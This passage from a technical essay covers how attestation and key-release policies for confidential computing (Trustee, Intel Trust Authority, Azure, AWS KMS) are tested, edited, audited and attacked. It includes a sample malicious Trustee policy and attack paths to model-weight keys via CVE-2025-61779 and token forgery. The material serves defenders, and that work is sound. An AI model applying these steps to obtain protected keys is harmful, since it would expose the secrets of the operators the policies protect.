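The starting token has to be a real one, because an author who mistakenly believes that the record is called `cpu` will use that name in both the policy and the test evidence, and every test will pass. Test evidence can also have too few entries. Styra's *Iteration in top-level assignment* describes a line like `gpu := input.gpus[_]` outside any rule, which works if the list has one entry but causes an error if it has several different ones. A policy with this line could pass its tests on a developer's single GPU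 and then refuse a production server with eight. Kosli offers a command that saves the exact input of a past evaluation so that authors can run a new version of the policy on it. An attestation service could do the same with tokens.

Tests also have to run on the engine that will evaluate the policy. Trustee switched its release policies to Regorus in version 0.9.0, so passing a test in OPA doesn't prove that a policy will work in Trustee. Trustee's own tests have expanded gradually. The notes for version 0.12.0 list new negative tests and a test for a non-trivial release policy, and the next version fixed the attestation policy for AMD machines.

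### Schema checks and linters

A schema lists the fields a document can have and their types. When an author publishes a policy, Kosli compiles it against the schema of its input, and compilation fails if the policy reads a field that isn't in the schema. A schema for Trustee's tokens would have caught `ear.status.executables` and, after the renaming, every use of `cpu`, whether the policy compares or negates it. A schema check is therefore the best protection against upgrades that break policies, provided someone first updates the schema and then rechecks the old policies.

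Kosli's schema doesn't define fields below a certain depth, so a mistyped name there still compiles. An attestation schema could easily have the same gap, since evidence varies most between makers at its deeper levels. Intel validates policies for several GPUs against a separate schema, but its documentation doesn't explain which mistakes this finds. A schema check would probably miss the quoted claim names in the first sample, because Rego treats them as ordinary text rather than references to fields.

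Linters check the policy's text for suspicious patterns. Regal, a linter for Rego, reports the `gpu := input.gpus[_]` line as an error by default. A linter could also find the quotation marks by flagging comparisons between two fixed strings, since their results never change. But a linter can't detect that `[1]` should have been `[0]`, or that a warning isn't good enough for model weights.

### Scanning the keys themselves

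In AWS, the most serious mistake is usually a second policy statement, often AWS's default one, that allows decryption without the attestation condition. A test from the enclave can't reveal this mistake.

A scanner can look for missing attestation conditions across a whole account. Prowler's *KMS enclave key requires kms:RecipientAttestation conditions on sensitive actions* describes one such check, which it rates as high severity. The scanner classifies a key as an enclave key if the key has a special tag, if the word "enclave" appears in its description, tags or aliases, or if its policy already mentions an attestation condition. It then reports any statement in the policies of those keys that allows a sensitive operation, such as `kms:Decrypt` or `kms:*`, without an attestation condition.

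The scanner skips the worst case, a key whose author forgot the condition entirely and called it `model-weights`, because nothing marks it as an enclave key. Adding the tag when creating the key solves this. Judging by its description, the check also looks only for the presence of a condition, so it would accept one that requires the all-zero measurements of a debug enclave. Its list of sensitive operations doesn't include `ReEncrypt`, and a key that relies on a separate denial might cause a false alarm.

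### Trying a policy on live requests

A company can test a new policy before enforcing it, because Intel can issue tokens even to machines that fail a policy. The company adds the new policy to each request alongside the old one, and the key service continues to require only the old one. Each token then shows whether the machine also passed the new policy. After a week without unexpected failures, the company changes the ID that the key service requires to the new policy's ID. `PolicyMustMatch` has to be off during the trial, because otherwise Intel wouldn't issue a token to a working machine that failed the new policy, and the machine would go offline.

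This finds policies that refuse too much but rarely ones that accept too much, because nearly all live requests come from the company's own healthy machines. A company should therefore also send requests that should be refused, using a secret that protects nothing. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires both positive and negative attestation tests, and a check of the audit records, after any update to Trustee, a verifier or the key manager. Such a test on the running service is also the only one in the table that detects a wrong file name or a forgotten restart.

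NVIDIA also tells operators to keep the previous reference values when they update the guest, so that they can roll back. They should store these values outside the live list, so that the old guest no longer qualifies for the key.

### How common are these mistakes?

The samples above were chosen because they contain mistakes, so they can't show how often policies go wrong. The studies of Rego in the previous section give a rough idea, but none of them reports separate figures for attestation. *Reparo*'s failure rate for published Rego policies also measures only validation, which is much easier to pass than making the right decision. Intel's `[2, 3]` sample, for example, would be valid in form if its missing comma were added, but it would still accept the wrong versions.

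*Reparo* reports how often generated Cedar policies agree with the originals, which is the nearest figure for policies that an AI model writes. For a key service, it matters a great deal whether a disagreement means that a key is wrongly refused or wrongly released. A model may also have learned from the documentation quoted here, so its policies need to be tested with bad evidence, just as a human author's do.

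## Who can change a policy, and who can tell which policy was applied?

Even a well-tested policy gives no protection if an attacker can replace it. In Trustee versions 0.5.0 to 0.14.0, anyone who could reach the server over the network could replace its attestation policy. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025), the server accepted a new policy from any copy of Trustee's client without checking that the sender had the administrator's key. Version 0.15.0 fixed the flaw.

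### From write access to the keys

Suppose the company guards its model weights with Trustee's built-in `--affirming` release policy, and an attacker uploads this attestation policy:

```
package policy
import rego.v1
executables := 3
hardware := 2
configuration := 2
```

None of these rules has a condition, so every machine now gets an affirming status. The attacker can request the key from a laptop without a TEE, using the sample attester's fake evidence. Nobody has changed the release policy, and the key broker applies it correctly.

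If the release policy relies only on the verdict, anyone who can change the appraisal policy in effect has access to the keys. An attacker who changes it can do less damage if the release policy also tests claims that come directly from the evidence. Trustee extracts these claims before it runs the appraisal policy, so the attacker's version can't alter them.

| Release policy | Attacker with fake evidence | Attacker with a TDX server |
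|---|---|---|
| Affirming status | **Released** | **Released** |
| Affirming status and the approved init-data hash | Refused | **Released** |
| The same, with checks on firmware, kernel and debugging | Refused | Refused |

The init-data hash alone is not enough, because an attacker who controls a TDX host can put the approved hash in the hardware field and start a modified guest that ignores the agent policy. The attestation policy would normally catch the modified guest, but the attacker has replaced it. The release rule has to repeat the main checks itself, with `ev` again standing for the evidence in the token:

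```
    ev.tdx.quote.body.mr_seam == "3603"
    ev.tdx.quote.body.mr_td == "91eb"
    ev.tdx.quote.body.rtmr_1 == "70c3"
    ev.tdx.quote.body.rtmr_2 == "3142"
    ev.tdx.td_attributes.debug == false
```

Without the last line, the attacker could start the approved guest in debug mode and read its memory. However, every kernel update now requires an edit to the release policy as well as a new reference value. That extra work seems justified for a key to model weights, though perhaps not for a minor password.

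OSV gives the flaw a severity of 8.7 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. These ratings describe the direct effect, a changed policy. But the flaw can also expose every secret in the key broker, which an administrator who sorts vulnerabilities by confidentiality impact could miss. Upgrading fixes the flaw but may not remove a malicious policy that is already in place, so the administrator should also compare the active policy with the intended one.

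Checks on the evidence also depend on the token being genuine. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-51997* (2024) describes an older flaw in which an attacker who intercepted a token could replace the public key inside it, rewrite the claims and sign the result with the matching private key. Trustee 0.8.0 accepted such a token. No release policy could have prevented this, because the attacker could write whatever claims the policy required. Version 0.8.2 fixed the flaw.

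### Who can edit each policy

| Policy | Who can change it | Available protection |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee's attestation and resource policies | Anyone with the administrator key or, on Kubernetes, with access to the stored policy | Limits on who can edit the cluster's settings |
| Intel Trust Authority policy | The customer's administrators and anyone with an Admin API key | A key service that requires a particular policy hash |
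| Azure Attestation policy | Users with a suitable role | Mandatory signatures |
| Azure Key Vault release policy | Users who can edit the key | Immutability |
| AWS key policy | Anyone the policy or, under the default statement, an IAM policy permits | A narrower administrator role |

Confidential Containers uses one administrator key to set both of Trustee's policies. Keeping the policies separate therefore doesn't divide control between two people, and anyone who steals the key can replace both. Setting `insecure_api` to true turns off the check for this key. Red Hat sets it to false, but the workshop guide by confidential-devhub sets it to true and gives the administrator's public key on the next line, so a hurried reader could think the key is still required.

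According to Red Hat's *Configure*, the Trustee operator stores both policies in Kubernetes config maps, which are ordinary settings objects. An administrator who can edit these objects can change the policies without the key. If Trustee runs on the same cluster as the workloads, the people whom confidential computing was meant to exclude may control who gets the keys.

Intel issues each customer two Admin API keys, which it says give access to almost every management function in its web portal. Someone who finds a copy of one of these keys in a deployment script could therefore be able to change a policy.

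In Azure Attestation's ordinary mode, called AAD after Azure Active Directory, Azure's roles determine who can change a policy. Isolated mode offers stronger protection because the person making the change must also sign it with a private key that matches one of the provider's policy management certificates, so a thief who has only an administrator's login can't change the policy. Microsoft's *Class AttestationAdministrationAsyncClient* describes this mode as intended for customers who do not trust Azure's directory and roles to manage the security of their enclaves.

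Customers choose isolated mode by uploading signer certificates when they create the provider, and without certificates the provider uses AAD mode, as Microsoft's *Quickstart* shows. Signing a policy in AAD mode gives little protection, because anyone with the right role can replace it with an unsigned one. Isolated mode requires only one valid signature, so a single signer can approve a policy change alone. A company should test whether an administrator can delete the provider and create one without signer certificates under the same name, because a Key Vault release policy identifies a provider by its address.

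Key Vault has the strictest control. Once a key's owner marks its release policy as immutable, nobody can change it, including the owner. This stops an administrator from loosening the policy, but also from removing a measurement that turns out to belong to vulnerable software. The company would have to disable the key, create another with a new policy, and use the new one to re-encrypt the key that decrypts the weights. Immutability doesn't cover decisions the policy leaves to others, such as which machines Microsoft counts as compliant.

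In AWS, an administrator with permission to edit the key policy can remove the attestation condition, decrypt the data key on an ordinary server, and restore the condition a minute later. Anyone who inspects the policy afterwards will find nothing wrong, and the edits and the decryption will appear only in the logs.

### Changes that need several approvals

A lone administrator can't change a policy if every change needs other people's approval. In *Trust Management as a Service*, Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020) describe PALÆMON, a research system that stores secrets and policies in an SGX enclave. They developed it partly for a machine-learning company whose customer trained models on the customer's own data. The company wanted to keep its code secret from the customer, who wanted to keep the data and models secret from the company.

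Each PALÆMON policy can name a board of stakeholders. A change works as follows:

1. The person or program requesting the change checks PALÆMON's own attestation, then presents the certificate that PALÆMON stored when the policy was created.
2. PALÆMON contacts each board member's approval service, using the address and certificate listed in the policy.
3. The approval service accepts or rejects the request. It may ask a person to log in with two factors, one of them biometric, or it may be a program that analyses the source code and checks its measurement.
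4. PALÆMON makes the change if enough members approve and no member with a veto objects.

Suppose the board has *n* members, of whom at most *f* are malicious or careless. PALÆMON then requires *f* + 1 approvals, so at least one reliable member must have agreed. If the unreliable members refuse to cooperate, the others can still approve an update only if there are enough of them:

n − f ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 2f + 1

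A board that expects two unreliable members therefore needs five people and three approvals. Approval by one reliable member doesn't guarantee a good policy, since an honest reviewer can overlook a mistake. Gregor and colleagues note that in practice all members usually have to approve. This lets any member block a harmful change, but an absent or stubborn member can also delay an urgent security fix.

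Dstack, a system for running containers in TEEs, records approvals of new code on a blockchain. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes two kinds of smart contract, which are programs that run on the blockchain. An AppAuth contract lists the permitted code hashes for one application and defines who must approve a new one. A KmsAuth contract controls which applications the key service may serve. To release an update, developers submit the new code's hash to the AppAuth contract, and the designated approvers, who might be developers, security auditors and user representatives, sign it. Once enough of them have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list, KmsAuth is updated accordingly, and the key service starts giving secrets to machines that run the new code. Each signature stays on the blockchain, where anyone can see who approved which hash.

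The contracts restrict only a key service that obeys them. *PASS* (2026), a paper on blockchain wallets, gives the formula by which dstack derives the key for a container *c* from its identifier:

key for c = HMAC(root key, identifier of c)

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key. Anybody who obtains the root key can compute every application's key without consulting a contract. In the simpler version of dstack, every server in the key service has a full copy of the root key, so an attacker needs to compromise only one server to get it. The other version splits the root key so that an attacker would have to compromise a set number of servers. A customer who relies on the public approvals should find out which version is in use.

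### What an auditor can reconstruct

To repeat a decision, an auditor needs the policy text, the claims, any reference values stored outside the policy and, if the policy depends on the time, when the decision was made. The services keep different parts of this information.

| Record | What it identifies | What an outside auditor could reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's token | The ID, revision number and hash of each customer policy, passed or failed | The verdict on each policy, if the customer supplies its text |
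| EAR policy identifiers | The name of each policy applied | The rules, if the verifier keeps old versions and shares them |
| Azure's `x-ms-policy-hash` | The policy text | Whether a text the customer supplies is the one Azure applied |
| AWS's CloudTrail log | The enclave's measurements, the time, and changes to the key policy | Which image used the key and under what rule, if the customer shares the log |

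According to Intel, the hash in its token lets a relying party check that nobody has modified the policy since its upload. The key service has to make this comparison itself. If it looks only for the policy's ID, an administrator may be able to weaken the policy under the same ID, and the key service will go on accepting the result. In Rego, a safer check would be:

```
    some p in input.policy_ids_matched
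    p.id == "b802"
    p.hash == "PApC"
```

The expected hash should come from a real token, because the hashes in Intel's printed sample are probably placeholders. Four policies with different IDs appear to share one hash in that sample, although two of them matched and two did not. The same policy text can't both pass and fail on the same evidence.

Intel's current policy format doesn't allow comments. A policy can require `tdx_mrtd` to equal `91eb`, but it has no place to record which firmware that is, who approved it or when it should expire. Authors have to keep this information in a separate document, which the policy's hash doesn't cover. It is sensible to keep a commented copy under version control, remove the comments automatically before each upload, and store the uploaded policy's hash with the commented copy.

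A policy identifier in an EAR is weaker evidence of which policy was applied than a hash of the policy. If a verifier replaces a policy and keeps its name, tokens issued before and after the change carry the same identifier. Veraison avoids this by using unique policy numbers.

An attacker can add a malicious kernel's measurement to Trustee's reference values without changing the policy text or its hash, so the auditor also needs a dated copy of those values. Intel's and Azure's policies normally include the expected values in the text that the service hashes. Neither auditors nor customers can see Intel's built-in policy.

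Azure has two policy hashes that an auditor could confuse. Microsoft explains that when an administrator uploads a policy, the service returns the signer's certificate, if there is one, and a hash of the whole uploaded document. The administrator can use this hash to confirm that the enclave received the right document. The hash covers the signature, so signing the same policy with another key changes it. The policy hash in an attestation token covers only the encoded policy text, so it doesn't match the first hash even when the policy is the same.

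For someone who can't read the policy, a hash shows only whether two tokens were issued under the same policy text. A customer of the model company could notice that the policy changed on a particular night and ask why. If the company later discloses the policy, the customer can confirm that it is the one that was in force. An outsider can also hash well-known policies, such as an Azure policy that permits everything, and look for a match. Even one extra space changes the hash, so the lack of a match doesn't rule out a policy with the same rules.

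### Who checks the verifier

An accurate record of the policy doesn't help if the verifier didn't apply the policy or produced false claims. One response is to run the verifier in its own TEE. kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) describes a cloud operator running Trustee in IBM Hyper Protect, a protected environment on IBM mainframes, so that the administrators of the operator's container cluster can't reach it. kvant calls the result "close to unbreakable", but memory protection doesn't restrict what the service accepts from outside. An attacker could have exploited CVE-2025-61779 on a Trustee server in any TEE, because the flaw was in the server's normal interface.

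A customer also needs a way to check that the protected verifier is the right one. Azure Attestation's signing certificates allow this, but according to Microsoft only in regions where the service runs in an SGX enclave. PALÆMON's clients can check the server's evidence themselves or rely on a certificate authority that has already checked it. That authority also runs in a TEE, and its list of acceptable PALÆMON versions is part of its program, so changing the list changes the authority's measurement.

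Checking a verifier with another verifier leaves the second verifier to be checked. The chain of checks has to end with software that the relying party runs itself and an expected measurement from a source it trusts. The software for this last check can be much simpler than a full verifier, because it only has to recognise one program on one type of hardware.

A full verifier can also be made simpler. *TrustMee*, the proposal to send the checking code along with the evidence, packages that code as a WebAssembly component, a small portable program. The verifier handles a request in these steps:

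1. The workload sends its evidence together with the component, or with the ID of one it has registered earlier.
2. The verifier checks that a trusted party, such as the chip maker, has signed the component.
3. The component checks the evidence inside the sandbox, including its signature, and returns the claims as JSON.
4. The verifier applies its own policy and reference values to the claims and signs an EAR.

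The verifier holds the policy, so the workload can't choose the acceptance rules, but it does choose the component. An attacker could send an old component with a valid signature and a known bug. *TrustMee* assumes that signed components contain no bugs that would produce a false result, so a real deployment would need a way to withdraw old ones. The prototype signs all its components with one simple key pair, and a production system would need a proper scheme for deciding whose signatures to accept.

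The prototype extends Trustee and supports AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The table compares its average times over 100 runs with those of ordinary Trustee.

| What *TrustMee* measured | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request, fetching certificates from the chip maker | 2.7% slower | 17.2% slower |
| Whole request, without network delays | About 4 times as long | 8.6% slower |
| Hardware-specific check alone | About 8 times as long | 6.3% slower |

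The sandbox is slow at cryptography because it can't use the processor's special instructions for it. The Intel figures understate the slowdown because the prototype uses a faster checking library than ordinary Trustee does. When both use the same library, the slowdown on Intel is similar to that on AMD. Even the largest slowdown would hardly matter for a model server that attests once at startup.

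### AI services that publish their rules

The policies discussed so far protect the company's weights. A person who sends a prompt to an AI service is instead concerned about the service's operator, who writes the policy that determines which machines can decrypt the prompt. Some services let outsiders see that policy.

Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* describes a confidential version of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, that the company previewed in 2024. The user's software encrypts each prompt with a public key from a key service. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, the key service gives the private key only to GPU machines that meet a "transparent key release policy". Before sending anything, the user's software verifies evidence that the key service manages the keys. The user therefore checks one key service instead of every GPU machine,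 and relies on the service's code to apply the published policy.

Google lets the user's device approve the policy. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, finds new words that many people type. The phone encrypts its words and uploads them with an access policy that names the permitted processing steps. A key service in a TEE, called the ledger, releases the decryption key only to those steps. One step limits how many words each phone can contribute, and another adds noise to the totals and drops rare words from the results. The ledger also prevents the same pipeline from analysing the data repeatedly, because averaging many noisy results could reveal what the noise hides.

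Before uploading, the phone checks that both the access policy and the evidence about the ledger appear in Rekor, a public log designed so that any later change to its entries can be detected. Google can publish a different policy for future uploads, but it can't apply that policy to words the phone has already sent. In this respect, the design is more like sealing than like an editable key service. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* applies the same approach to data about how people use generative AI, and also uses a key service that releases keys only for steps the device has approved.

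Outside researchers can inspect the logged policies and the programs' source code for any step that reveals too much. Users depend on somebody doing this. They also depend on the phone's software, which Google also supplies, to carry out the check before each upload. The log means that Google can't use a secret policy without also changing the phone's software, and that a harmful policy would leave public evidence, although a policy can appear there without anyone having reviewed it. Van Overveldt and Ramage acknowledge that the guarantees also depend on the TEEs, which remain vulnerable to attackers who infer secrets from side channels such as timing.

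Other logs cover code rather than key-release rules. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the log for Google's Private AI Compute, which runs AI models on data from users' devices. The review included how the system matches running programs to logged ones. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) examines a Microsoft service designed to record every code upgrade of the services that use it and to let customers query the deployment history. If a service's release policy is part of its logged code, such a history also shows when the policy changed. But if administrators can edit the policy separately, as they can in Trustee, the rules could change while the logged program stays the same.
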